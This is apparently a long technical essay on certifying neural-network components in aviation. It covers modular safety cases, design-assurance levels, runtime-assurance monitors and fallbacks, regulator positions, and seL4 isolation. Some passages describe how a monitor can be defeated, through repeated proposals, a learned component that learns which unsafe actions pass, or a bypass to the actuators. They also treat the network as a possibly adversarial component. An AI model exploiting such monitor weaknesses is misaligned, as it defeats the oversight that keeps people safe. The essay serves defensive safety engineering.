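Rushby's example is Concorde's tyres. In normal operation, the tyres carry the aircraft's weight and give off heat after the wheels retract. A tyre supplier can work to requirements for both. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, a hazard that wouldn't show up in any normal interface between tyre and tank. The same tyre might not pose this danger on a different aircraft, so somebody has to examine the tyre on the aircraft rather than on its own. Rushby concluded that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible.

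He then turned to the smaller goal of showing that several software functions can safely share a computer on a given aircraft. With the controllers for an engine and its thrust reverser, for example, engineers can prove properties of each controller by assuming something about the other, and then show that each satisfies what the other's proof assumed. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, a standard technique for proving software correct.

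The reasoning is circular, which can make it unsound. Suppose two computers exchange data, and each guarantees that it will send good data as long as it receives good data from the other. Both could send bad data forever without either breaking its guarantee. Sound versions of the method avoid this, typically by making each guarantee depend only on what the other parts did at earlier moments.

Certification also requires more than a proof that software works correctly. It has to establish that the system can't go badly wrong even when other things go wrong. Rushby therefore gives each component several guarantees, one for normal operation and others for various degrees of failure. For example, the thrust reverser might normally use data from the engine controller, but it also checks that the data are recent and intact, and does something safe if they are not.

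He ranks the guarantees by level, with 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for worse failures. If a component has internal faults of severity *i* and its neighbours all deliver guarantees at level *i* or better, the component must also deliver level *i* or better. This rule prevents what he calls a domino effect. If the engine controller drops to level 1, the thrust reverser may also drop to level 1, but that must not then push the engine controller down to level 2.

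Rushby's rule is that no component should let another control its progress. Sensible-looking designs can violate it. To avoid losing data, an engineer might make one program wait for an acknowledgement each time it sends data to another. If the receiving program fails, the acknowledgement never comes and the sender stops too. A monitor must therefore never wait for a neural network's output. If the network misses its deadline, the monitor should treat the missing output as rejected.

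All of this relies on partitioning. A failed program may overwrite other programs' memory, so the protection has to come from outside it. In later slides of *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby describes architectures that guarantee some system properties without depending on the components, which may be faulty or even malicious. He adds that engineers must also look for interfaces they have overlooked, such as "interaction through the plant", the plant being the physical machine that the components control.

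### Safety cases in modules

Safety engineers, particularly in Britain, have applied the same thinking to the written argument. Many draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which links claims, called goals, to their evidence and records the context in which each claim applies. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) extended GSN so that engineers could divide a large safety case into modules.

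Each module has an interface listing the goals it supports, the evidence and context it uses, and any goals it needs other modules to support. To join two modules, an engineer first looks for a goal that one needs and the other supports. The engineer then checks that the modules' evidence and context are consistent, and records the result as a contract. If one module's argument holds between 10 and 20°C and the other's between 20 and 30°C, the engineer cannot join them, even if their goals match.

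Dividing a safety case into modules helps when something changes. Kelly considers two applications, A and B, running on one computer. The safety case has a module for each application and another for the interactions between them.

- If engineers rewrite A but it still meets its contracts, they reopen only A's module.
- If A now interacts differently with B, they also reopen the interaction module. B's module can stay closed if it still receives the same assurances.
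- If they change how the computer manages memory, new unintended interactions become possible, and every module may need revision.

Kelly does not expect the modules for individual parts to form a complete argument when joined, so combined effects and interactions need modules of their own. Bate and Kelly (2003) add that the system's architecture must also be designed for properties such as independence, since a modular argument would have little support if the parts of the system were heavily interdependent.

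The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of British aerospace companies, tried the method on an aircraft system in a programme that the Ministry of Defence funded in 2006. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, reports that the participants found Kelly's contract tables hard to use. A table could record that one goal supported another but had no place for the reasoning, which was sometimes complicated. The group proposed writing each contract as its own small GSN argument.

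In one of their examples, a module about applications depends on the claim that the computer prevents undesired communication between them. A module about the computer provides a claim about partitioning, but a note lower in that module limits the argument to two partitions, p and q. If the contract copied only the top-level claim and not the reasoning beneath it, the safety case would cover partitions for which nobody had any evidence.

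Matching the two modules' contexts proved harder still, because the computer's module may refer to operating-system modes that the applications' engineers have never heard of. Fenn and colleagues argue that the contexts need not match exactly, but that the supporting claim must hold in the context where the other module needs it and all the contexts must be consistent with one another. They left the method for demonstrating this to further work.

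When engineers can write contracts as logical formulas, software can do part of the checking. Tools such as AGREE take a model of the system's architecture with a contract attached to each component. They search for a sequence of events in which every component satisfies its contract but the system property still fails. If none exists, the contracts imply the property. Collins Aerospace and its partners in the US military research programme Assured Autonomy planned to apply this kind of reasoning to learned components, alongside monitors that act during operation. However, the analysis assumes that each component satisfies its contract, so engineers have to show separately that the real component does.

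### Contracts for a taxiing aircraft

Suppose an aircraft like TaxiNet's has a platform, a neural network, a monitor and a fallback. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The wheels reach the runway edge when the aircraft is 15 m from the centreline, whatever its heading. A conventional speed governor, which the network can't control, holds the aircraft to 5 m/s. The monitor gets the aircraft's position from satellite navigation. The fallback brakes at 2 m/s².

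| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Every program respects the usage domain, or the platform contains it when it does not; hardware faults are of the kinds the design allows for | Each program keeps its memory and time slots; the network's output reaches the steering only through the monitor |
| Neural network | ? | ? |
| Monitor | The platform's guarantees hold; the measured position is wrong by at most 2 m | The fallback has control within 0.2 s of the measured offset passing 5 m, or of the position data becoming stale |
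| Fallback | Speed is at most 5 m/s; the brakes deliver 2 m/s² | The aircraft stops within 6.25 m |

The claim for the whole system is that the aircraft never runs off the side of the runway. When the measured offset reaches 5 m, the true offset is at most 7 m. The aircraft can travel another 1 m in the 0.2 s before the fallback takes over, and 6.25 m more while it stops. Even if all of that travel were directly sideways, the aircraft would stop at most 14.25 m from the centreline, which is 0.75 m inside the runway edge.

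Nothing in this sum depends on the neural network, but the sum covers only runway excursions. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Proving that requires a real contract for the network, such as "position error under 1 m whenever the runway is visible". The requirement would then follow if the steering controller could keep the aircraft within 1.5 m using estimates that accurate.

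The network cannot support this guarantee. Fremont and colleagues saw TaxiNet fail in conditions such as dim light or the aircraft's own shadow, and a person would probably have called the runway visible in all of them. The guarantee was therefore false, at least for that version of the network, and nobody can derive a true one by inspecting its two million weights.

An engineer could narrow the assumption to daylight, with no shadow in view and no crossing ahead, but these exclusions would cover only the failures that testers happened to find. Some other part would also have to guarantee the conditions, and no part of the aircraft can control daylight or shadows. A detector could check for shadows and stop the network from steering when it found one. The detector would then be a second monitor, and the assurance would come from it and the fallback.

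Another option is to weaken the guarantee to a probability. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) do this for a taxiing system of this design. They describe the network's accuracy as a probability distribution of its errors, and use a statistical model to express how uncertain that distribution is. This is more informative than a test score alone, but it gives little information about conditions unlike those in the data, a weakness of learned components that Asaadi and colleagues point out. It also cannot replace the 2 m limit in the sum above, which needs a maximum error. Successive camera images are also nearly identical, so a shadow that causes an error in one image will probably keep causing errors for several seconds.

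The only guarantees left for the network's row are that an answer arrives on time and lies within a permitted range. The platform enforces the timing and a simple check enforces the range, so the network itself contributes no guarantees to the safety argument.

### The two arguments compared

Rushby writes that, in the worst case, engineers may be able to show that one function is safe with no assumptions about another, which may then do anything, including things that look malicious. Composing a neural network with a certified surrounding stack is an example of this worst case. The network's contract guarantees nothing about its output, so the contracts of the other parts have to support the entire safety claim.

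Rushby also describes how an assembly can have a guarantee that one of its parts lacks. The software that controls an engine may fail, but a mechanical backup can still shut the engine down safely. Similarly, the network, monitor and fallback together form a taxiing function that either steers the aircraft or stops it on the runway. Engineers working on the rest of the aircraft can treat this assembly as an ordinary part with that limited guarantee.

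| | Composition | Surrounding stack |
|---|---|---|
| What each part must prove | Every part satisfies its contract, in normal operation and under the stated failures | The platform, monitor, fallback and their sensors satisfy theirs; the network proves nothing about its output |
| What the whole can claim | Any property the contracts imply, such as staying within 1.5 m | Only what holds whatever the network does, such as staying on the runway |
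| What a change reopens | The changed part, and its neighbours if its contract changes | For a new network, its isolation and command limits; for a new monitor, fallback or sensor, the same as in composition |
| What evidence is reused | Each part's evidence, where its assumptions still hold | Evidence for the conventional parts, where their assumptions still hold |
| Where the argument breaks | A contract is false, contexts conflict, or a hazard arises outside the interfaces | The same, for the conventional parts; also where no safe fallback exists |

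In practice the two can overlap. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of safety-argument templates for the UK's defence laboratory, including one for a sensor based on machine learning and another for a monitor architecture around a learned component. A project could use both, presenting what evidence it has for the network and relying on the monitor where that evidence is insufficient. Whether the monitor also justifies a lower DAL for the network is a separate question.

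Composition is the stronger method when every part has a credible contract. It can show both that a system avoids accidents and that it does its job well, and it shows how far the effects of a change spread. Suppose a manufacturer replaces the satellite receiver with one whose error can reach 3 m. The monitor's assumption no longer holds, and the sum becomes 15.25 m, which is enough to put the wheels over the edge. The engineers can work this out before the aircraft moves. Lowering the monitor's threshold from 5 m to 4 m would make the safety argument valid again, but the aircraft would stop more often.

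This advantage disappears for a part with no credible contract, and entering one anyway is worse than leaving it out. If an engineer entered "position error under 1 m whenever the runway is visible", a tool like AGREE would accept it and might well report the 1.5 m requirement as proved. The stack supports a weaker claim, but one that doesn't rest on a false statement about the network.

Neither method copes well with hazards that arise between the parts. Suppose the network steers off course so often that repeated stops heat the brakes until they deliver only 1 m/s². The stopping distance doubles to 12.5 m, and the aircraft could end up 20.5 m from the centreline, well onto the grass. The network's mistakes have weakened the brakes through the aircraft's physical behaviour, even though the network sent the brakes no message and the partitioning is intact. Rushby warns about this kind of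 overlooked interaction.

The fallback's guarantee can create a new hazard. An aircraft that stops on a runway has avoided running onto the grass, but it's now an obstacle for the next aircraft to land. The contract doesn't cover this hazard because the other aircraft is outside the system it describes.

Once engineers have identified such hazards, either method can account for them. The engineers could limit the number of stops, measure the brake temperature, or require air traffic control to keep the runway clear until the aircraft has left it. In the safety case, these measures would go in Kelly's separate modules for interactions. But someone still has to study the whole aircraft and the airport around it to find the hazards, as with Concorde's tyres.

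## Does a monitor reduce what must be shown about the learned component?

The safety argument for the taxiing aircraft does not depend on the neural network's output, but an authority would still expect the applicant to assign the network a development assurance level (DAL). Aviation rules allow a lower level for a part that cannot cause an accident by itself. They also set a minimum, which for the worst accidents is high enough to be a problem for a neural network.

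### How independent parts share the burden

The rules come from ARP4754A, SAE International's 2010 guide to developing civil aircraft and their systems. Its 2023 successor, ARP4754B, keeps the basic approach. Before applying DO-178C, engineers use the guide to give each function a DAL based on the worst failure it could cause, then assign levels to the hardware and software that perform the function.

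A part that could cause a catastrophe on its own needs level A. If a catastrophe would require errors in several independent parts at once, designers can either keep one part at level A and lower the others by up to two levels, or lower two of the parts by one level each.

| Failure condition | One part could cause it alone | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One part at A, the others no lower than C | Two parts at B, any others no lower than C |
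| Hazardous | B | One part at B, the others no lower than D | Two parts at C, any others no lower than D |

If an error in a part could by itself cause a lesser failure, the part needs at least the level for that failure, even if the table allows a lower one. For example, a network behind a level B monitor could not drop to level D if its errors alone could cause a major failure condition, which calls for level C.

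The parts must also be independent in what they are meant to do and in how engineers develop them. If the taxiing aircraft's monitor took its position from the same camera software as the network, one error in that software could mislead both, so the designers could not claim the reduction.

Now suppose that running off the runway at high speed is catastrophic. For this to happen, the network must steer the aircraft off course and the monitor or fallback must fail to stop it. Under the first option, the monitor and fallback are at level A and the network is at level C. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines this allocation for neural networks and points out that a design can take the credit only once. If the aircraft's designers have already lowered the level of the whole taxiing system because something else would stop the aircraft,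 they cannot lower the network's level again because of the monitor inside that system.

### Which designs earn the reduction

A monitor is one of seven design patterns that Fenn and colleagues consider. The simplest is a single channel, in which the network performs the function alone and inherits every safety requirement on it. They consider this acceptable only where those requirements are minimal.

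In the second pattern, a monitor disconnects the network's output or marks it as invalid. This protects against wrong answers but leaves the aircraft without the function, so it works only if that loss is tolerable. An aircraft that can stop on the ground can tolerate it, but an aircraft in flight could not if the network were its only means of control.

The third pattern adds a backup instead of a monitor. With conventional software, ARP4754A allows a level A primary function and a level C backup. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing these levels when the primary is a neural network. The backup handles loss of the function, but it takes over only when the primary reports its own failure, which a neural network may not detect. When the aircraft's shadow caused errors in TaxiNet's position estimates, the network kept producing estimates as usual.

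Combining the monitor and the backup removes both weaknesses, and the result is runtime assurance, their fourth pattern. When the surrounding stack has to be at level A, they list three requirements under current development practice:

1. Engineers must develop the learned component to at least level C.
2. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the component in all operating conditions.
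3. No failure of the component may cause the monitor to fail.

Fenn and colleagues find it unclear whether a neural network can satisfy the first requirement, or whether any monitor of a neural network can satisfy the second. Partitioning and other forms of isolation may satisfy the third.

The levels can also be hard to keep separate. For example, a program might crop and rescale camera images before the network uses them. If the monitor uses the same processed images, the program also needs level A, because an error in a level C program could corrupt the input to a level A monitor. Designers can avoid this by giving the monitor its own input checks and leaving routine image processing on the network's side.

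A less obvious problem is that the monitor's design may depend on tests of the network. Engineers might design the monitor to hand over to the fallback in dim light because tests showed that the network performs badly there. Those tests are part of the network's development, which needs only level C rigour. If they put the threshold for dim light in the wrong place, even a correctly implemented level A monitor will enforce the wrong threshold. A monitor that compares the aircraft's measured position with a fixed limit avoids this problem because the limit comes from the width of the runway, not from tests of the network.

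### Designs that need more evidence about the network

The other three patterns keep using the network's output or rely on it in part of the operating domain. They protect against some errors, but the safety argument depends on properties of the network.

Value overriding replaces an uncertain estimate with a worst-case value. In the braking example, a network might estimate how well the tyres grip the road. When it outputs high uncertainty, the stack assumes braking of 3 m/s² and keeps the vehicle 40 m from the obstacle. But if the network mistook a wet road for a dry one with high confidence, the stack would use 6 m/s² and the vehicle would crash as before. Value overriding therefore needs evidence that the network's uncertainty estimates are reliable, including on inputs unlike its training data.

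Some versions also tolerate more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Fenn and colleagues think this conflicts with an aviation principle that requires margins for unforeseeable conditions. They warn that many small reductions in margin, each made to improve performance, can together make the operation much riskier than the one the authority approved.

Function modification changes every output in a fixed way. One method, proposed for cars, enlarges the boxes that a network draws around objects in an image. Each box's score is the area it shares with the object's true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

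For example, suppose an object is 10 pixels wide and the network's box covers only the leftmost 8, at the correct height. The score is 0.8. If the software stretches the box around its own centre, the box must become 1.5 times as wide to reach the object's far edge. A theorem gives the smallest enlargement that works for all the scores found during development. But the guarantee does not cover lower scores in service, and if the network misses the object completely, there is no box to enlarge. The pattern therefore requires evidence that the network generalises, meaning it performs as well on new inputs as it did in development.

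Input partitioning gives different situations to different programs. Fenn and colleagues describe a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which neural networks handle most situations and a lookup table handles those where the networks perform poorly. Only one is in use at a time, so nothing protects the aircraft if that one is wrong. The network must meet the full DAL of the function, as it would in a single channel. The table must also be correct against the specification for the whole function, so it could handle every situation itself. The networks are used because they need much less memory and power.

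### Can a neural network reach level C?

Moving from level A to level C removes few of DO-178C's objectives. The standard has 71 at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. At level C, engineers still have to write detailed software requirements, trace them to the code and measure structural coverage, although the coverage measure can be simpler than at level A. A network that works from camera images therefore faces the same obstacles at level C as at level A.

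The large drop in required evidence is between levels C and D, and Cofer thought early neural networks might be usable at level D. A level B monitor could allow a network to drop to D if the accident would be classed as hazardous at worst and the network's own errors have only minor effects. If the accident could be catastrophic, the network must stay at level C or higher.

The alternative is to satisfy level C with learning assurance, which is evidence about the data, the training and how well the trained model generalises. For example, the engineers of a taxiing network would define the light, weather and runway markings it must handle. They would show that the training images represent those conditions, that they labelled the images correctly, and that the network performs well on images it has not seen. They would also show that the program installed on the aircraft behaves like the model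 they tested.

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for this work, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describes the seventh draft. That draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and applicants cannot use it for anything above level C.

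The highest level in the new standard is thus the lowest that ARP4754A permits for a part that contributes to a catastrophe. The draft leaves the existing system-level standards in place, so designers would first assign levels to the parts and then apply the new standard to the network. In principle, an applicant could develop a network to level C under ED-324 and place it behind a level A monitor. Without the monitor, the network would need level A, for which the draft offers no method. Even with learning assurance, the applicant would still need to show that the monitor detects every failure condition of the network.

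Publication of ED-324 has slipped. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a publication target of 31 December 2026. The first issue excludes reinforcement learning, and a report on that topic is due in June 2027.

### An argument that leaves the network out

American military aircraft have their own airworthiness criteria, listed in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C with suggested methods for showing that an aircraft meets each one. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) tested how far runtime assurance could satisfy these criteria for an aircraft controlled by a neural network. Their design uses a safety filter rather than a switch.

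The paper describes the usual reasoning as "C and V, therefore P": if the controller has the required properties C and the vehicle has the required properties V, the aircraft has the safety properties P. The filter changes this to "C′ and R and V′, therefore P", where R is the properties of the filter, and C′ and V′ are simpler requirements on the controller and vehicle. The benefit comes from replacing C, which nobody can verify for a complex network, with requirements that are easier to verify.

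Rowanhill and colleagues went through the relevant criteria in sections 14 and 15 of the handbook and kept the handbook's own methods where they were practical. They found two criteria for which those methods would require impractically complete verification of the network. Criterion 14.3.3 concerns whether software contributes to hazards, and criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the system's functions. For these, they wrote a safety argument in GSN, the notation Kelly used for his modular safety cases. Its main steps are as follows.

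1. Every command from the network passes through the filter.
2. The filter passes on only commands that satisfy the aircraft's safety constraints.
3. If the aircraft satisfies the constraints now, the filter can find a command that will satisfy them in the next cycle too.
4. The filter's algorithm is fast and reliable enough to do this in flight.
5. The control barrier functions, which define the safe region, correctly represent the constraints, and the filter can satisfy all of them together.

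The fifth step needs the most supporting detail. Engineers must show that their models of the aircraft are good enough, that their limits on disturbances such as wind are realistic, and that the aircraft follows commands as closely as the mathematics assumes. They must then test the result in simulation, including in awkward cases and in conditions outside the normal range.

Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence, although their table of evidence types adds up to 55. The largest group, with 11 items, is mathematical proof and analysis. Other groups cover the assumptions about other parts that each part depends on, inputs to the simulations, and expert review. None of the types is specific to training data or generalisation. Rowanhill and colleagues do recommend testing the complete system in representative scenarios, but they treat this as support for the argument, not proof.

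This argument moves the burden of proof from the network to the stack about as far as anyone could, and it still has gaps. For criterion 14.3.3, it covers only hazards that the filter's constraints rule out. If the constraints only keep the aircraft away from obstacles and inside a permitted area, the argument does not cover a network that uses up the fuel too early. Engineers would have to add a constraint for that hazard or deal with it another way.

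Rowanhill and colleagues also ran out of time to analyse other important parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6, on systems and control behaviour. They left faults in the implementation to the handbook's standard methods. Most importantly, their argument is for an abstract design. It lists the evidence a project would have to collect, but nobody had collected it for a particular aircraft or submitted the case to an airworthiness authority for approval. They say domain experts and regulators must always vet such arguments.

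### What regulators accept

No civil aviation authority has a general rule that a monitor makes evidence about the learned component unnecessary. The authorities differ on how much a monitor can reduce the evidence required.

In Europe, the detailed rules are still proposals. EASA published the first, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It sets general requirements for AI that assists people or works with them, and a second proposal will apply those requirements to particular areas of aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses.

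EASA told the trade publication Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system can be and forbids learning during operation. The required assurance depends partly on the safety impact, as it does for conventional systems. If a monitor lowers the network's DAL, it should therefore reduce the learning assurance required. This reasoning does not extend to replacing learning assurance altogether, because the proposal treats assurance of the learning process as part of what makes the system acceptable.

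The concept paper that EASA released for comment in June 2026 extends coverage to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which no person may be present during the operation (EASA, 2026). It is non-binding guidance on where the rules are heading. EASA's framework treats AI assurance and safety risk mitigation as separate building blocks, which suggests that a protective architecture is meant to add to learning assurance.

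In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that the amount of assurance should match both the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the AI. But it also says that a model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and training, so applicants need evidence about both.

The same paper contains one exception that resembles the argument for runtime assurance. An approved organisation may not need to qualify an AI tool it uses in its work if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output, as the checker does for the sorting program. The exception covers only these tools, not functions aboard an aircraft. Fully verifying a taxiing network's output would mean confirming that each steering command was correct, while a monitor confirms only that the aircraft can still stop on the runway.

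The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance calls for AI to enter aviation step by step and distinguishes systems that are fixed after training from those that continue to learn. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods of assurance, so applicants cannot use it to show compliance. The FAA does recognise ARP4754A, which allows a monitor to reduce the assurance level required of the network. The applicant would then have to agree with the FAA on how to show that the network meets that lower level.

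British military aviation guidance already in force gives the architecture a larger role. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends reducing the AI's criticality as far as practicable, for instance with conventionally developed safety monitors. It says the authority cannot yet prescribe how to resolve the problems with requirements and verification unless the architecture provides some protection.

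The notice still requires applicants to set performance targets for the AI and to demonstrate, with confidence that matches the risk, that it meets them. Testing cannot cover all foreseeable conditions and, according to the notice, is no substitute for appropriate development assurance. The architecture thus reduces what applicants must show about the network and protects against the uncertainty that remains.

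### Does the component still need evidence of its own?

ASTM F3269, the standard for runtime assurance, takes the more permissive view that an aircraft can use a function with no DO-178C evidence if an assured monitor and recovery function limit what that function can do. This view rests on the induction proof, in which the learned component may take any action its actuators allow. If the monitor, the fallback and their assumptions are sound, evidence that the component usually behaves well adds nothing to the proof. Requiring that evidence would also remove much of the reason for using runtime assurance.

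The drafters mainly had unmanned aircraft in mind, which makes their position easier to defend. Losing an unmanned aircraft over empty ground may injure no one. The function may then need a much lower DAL to begin with, which also lowers the floor for the learned component.

Fenn and colleagues take the other view and apply the level C floor to a network behind a level A monitor. They base this on established development practice and on doubts about whether a monitor can catch everything. The floor also guards against errors in the safety argument. If the engineers have overlooked a hazard, the monitor will not be designed to detect it, and the quality of the learned component may be all that prevents an accident.

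In the wet-road example, the monitor assumed braking twice as strong as the tyres could provide. At 15 m/s, a learned controller that habitually stayed 50 m from obstacles would not have exposed the mistake, because the vehicle needed only 40 m to stop. A controller that drove up to the monitor's limit of 20.8 m and then accelerated would have caused a collision. The proof treats the two controllers as equally safe only because it assumes the braking figure is correct.

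This supports asking for some evidence about the learned component, but that evidence has to cover the conditions the monitor gets wrong. A thousand tests on dry roads might show that the controller normally keeps its distance, but they would not show whether it does so on wet roads, where the monitor's braking figure is wrong. A tester who thought to include wet roads might also notice the error in that figure.

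## Can the learned component be replaced without redoing the safety case?

Engineers retrain neural networks much more often than they redesign brakes, and a safety case that includes evidence about the network needs new evidence for each version. If the case depends only on the surrounding stack, engineers could in principle retrain the network, or swap it for another supplier's, without changing the safety case. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which this is possible. The paper is a draft preprint from September and has not yet passed peer review, but its main proof is short enough to follow in full.

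The paper covers anything that proposes actions, including trained controllers, language-model planners and search programs. It also identifies a common type of monitor for which replacing the learned component does require redoing the safety case.

### The retry problem

Suppose a monitor tests each proposed action, perhaps with a few random simulations or a score from a second trained model, and wrongly admits 5% of the unsafe ones. If the network makes one proposal per cycle and a rejection always triggers the fallback, an unsafe proposal has a 5% chance of getting through. But many planners try again after a rejection, and others generate dozens of candidates and use the best one that passes, so the monitor has more chances to admit an unsafe action.

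In Wan and colleagues' example, every available action is unsafe. The monitor judges each one from a separate noisy measurement, so its errors are independent. If it wrongly admits each action with probability α, the chance that it admits at least one of k actions is:

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With α = 0.05, this is 0.40 for 10 actions and 0.92 for 50. Repeated attempts are enough, even if the planner isn't malicious.

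The inflation is smaller when the monitor's errors tend to occur together. If a single sensor fault makes the monitor wrong about either every action or none, 50 proposals are no riskier than one. In the worst case, the errors never coincide, and the chance of at least one error among k actions is kα. With α = 0.05, that is 0.5 for 10 actions and 1 for 20. An engineer who doesn't know how the errors are related has to plan for the worst case.

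A new network can raise the risk even if the monitor is unchanged. If the old network proposed one action per cycle and the new one proposes 50, the monitor's measured 5% error rate still holds for each proposal but no longer describes the risk to the vehicle. Limiting the number of attempts would help, but not if the network had learned during training which unsafe actions tend to pass the monitor.

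### Certifying a set of actions

To fix this, the monitor computes a set of only safe actions, and the switch carries out a proposal only if it is in that set. An action is safe if it breaks no safety rule and leaves the fallback able to recover.

The vehicle in the braking example is travelling at 15 m/s with a sensor that may overestimate the gap by up to 2 m. If the sensor reads 22.25 m, the true gap could be as short as 20.25 m, which is just enough room to coast for one cycle and then stop. The certified set is therefore every command from full braking up to zero acceleration. However many commands the network proposes, and however it selects among them, the switch blocks any command outside the set. Every command inside the set is safe as long as the sensor error stays within 2 m.

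The relevant risk is now the chance that the set contains any unsafe action at all, whether or not the network proposes it. Let Âₜ be the set the monitor certifies at step t, and let A(xₜ) be the actions that are truly safe in the vehicle's actual state xₜ. The monitor fails at step t if Âₜ is not contained in A(xₜ). Let αₜ be an upper limit on the chance of that failure, whatever has happened so far. Let η be the residual risk in the design-time safety argument, such as the chance of a gust too strong for the fallback. Over T steps, the theorem states:

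P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

This limit holds for every learned component, including one that has access to the vehicle's true state and the certified set and whose outputs are aimed at causing an accident. It also holds if someone replaces the component during a run.

The proof starts with a run in which the design-time argument holds and every certified set is sound. At each step, the switch either carries out a proposal from the set, which is safe, or engages the fallback from a state in which it can still recover. By the same induction as for the switching rule, the run contains no violation. A violation therefore requires an unsound set at some step or a failure of the design-time argument. The probability that at least one of these events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is the right-hand side of the formula. The proof requires no assumption about how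 the component chooses its proposals.

Wan and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition on the monitor would give the same protection against unsafe proposals. Whenever the certified set contains an unsafe action, some possible component would propose it. For the worst component, the chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal therefore equals the chance that the set contains an unsafe action. The monitor in the retry example does not meet the condition, because with 50 unsafe candidates, the set of actions it would admit contains an unsafe one 92% of the time. Wan and colleagues do not claim that the condition is necessary for avoiding accidents, since an action without a guaranteed recovery may still be harmless.

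Older designs already meet the condition if their monitor receives the vehicle's true state and uses a correct model. The worst-case switching rule certifies either every command the actuators can carry out or none. A safety filter's barrier condition defines the set of permitted commands before the filter checks the network's choice.

### What the sum demands

The formula adds up the risks from every step. At ten decisions a second, an hour contains 36,000 steps. Aviation's usual limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which allows a risk of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step, or one unsound set in 36 trillion, even if η is zero. With a risk of 5% per step, the sum reaches 1 after two seconds and no longer provides a useful bound. The true risk may be well below the sum, especially if errors cluster in a few moments, but engineers would have to prove that separately.

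Wan and colleagues' solution is to separate two kinds of error. The monitor may be wrong about the state of the vehicle, or wrong about which actions are safe in a given state. Measurements are noisy, so chance always plays some part in estimating the state. Choosing the safe actions need not involve chance at all. Given a range of states that the vehicle might be in, a fixed calculation can find the actions that are safe in every one of them. Engineers verify that calculation once, at design time, and it then adds no risk at any step. The limit becomes:

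P(violation) ≤ Γ + η

Γ is the chance that the vehicle's true state falls outside the estimated range at any time during the run. The braking monitor already uses such a range, defined by its 2 m allowance.

Γ still has to be tiny, and the theorem does not help achieve that. But engineers now have to justify one figure for the whole run instead of 36,000, and that figure concerns sensors and estimation, which have an established theory. They can still get it wrong, for example by giving a separate 95% range for each of the 13 quantities in a state. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are right at once only 51% of the time. The paper also proves that when the sensors cannot distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one, no monitor can be both reliable and useful.

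### No bypass as a security claim

The theorem applies only if every action passes through the switch. If the network can sometimes write directly to the actuators, its behaviour at those times is unbounded.

A bypass can also be part of the monitor's own logic. Wan and colleagues give the example of a monitor that skips its check when the component reports high confidence. Such a monitor would never check a component that always reports high confidence. A monitor can, however, safely use the component's suggestions to shrink the certified set. The theorem also assumes a single gate between the component and the actuators, so an aircraft with separate monitors for steering and thrust would need further analysis.

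Because the theorem allows for a component that tries to cause harm, the no-bypass condition has to hold against one too. This is a security requirement, and it is stronger than fault tolerance. A tester can check fault tolerance by crashing the network's program a hundred times and confirming that the monitor keeps running, but the safety case needs to show that no program running in the network's place could reach the steering or alter the monitor.

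Even a network that only turns images into steering angles usually runs alongside camera drivers, image decoders and a large machine-learning library. An attacker who finds a flaw in any of them can gain all the access the network's program has. Software agents that write and run their own code pose the problem more directly.

### What a verified kernel proves and assumes

The strongest evidence for this kind of claim comes from seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of C. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. In 2009, its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the C code does what its specification requires and nothing else. They have extended the proof to the binary code for some processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler there.

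Programs on seL4 can use memory, devices and message channels only through capabilities. A capability refers to one such object and lists what its holder may do with it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes two proved properties that are directly relevant to bypass. Authority confinement means that no program can gain more access than the system's access policy allows. Integrity means that no program, whatever it does, can modify data the policy does not let it modify.

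If the network's only link to the rest of the system is a capability to send messages to the monitor, its program can change its own data, the monitor's message buffer and the monitor's execution state, for instance by waking the monitor when a message arrives. It can't change the monitor's other data or the steering driver. This is very close to the no-bypass condition, although the monitor still has to handle malformed messages correctly.

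The proofs depend on the system's configuration. If an integrator mistakenly gives the network access to the steering driver, the kernel will correctly enforce the wrong policy. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists further conditions. The hardware must work as specified. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, as must the management of caches and address translation. Devices that access memory directly must be absent or well behaved.

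Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, adds that the verification covers only one processor core. Multicore verification was still in progress in July, according to Sillitoe (2026) in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*. A monitor also needs guaranteed processor time, but the version of seL4 that gives each program a time budget has so far been proved correct only for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

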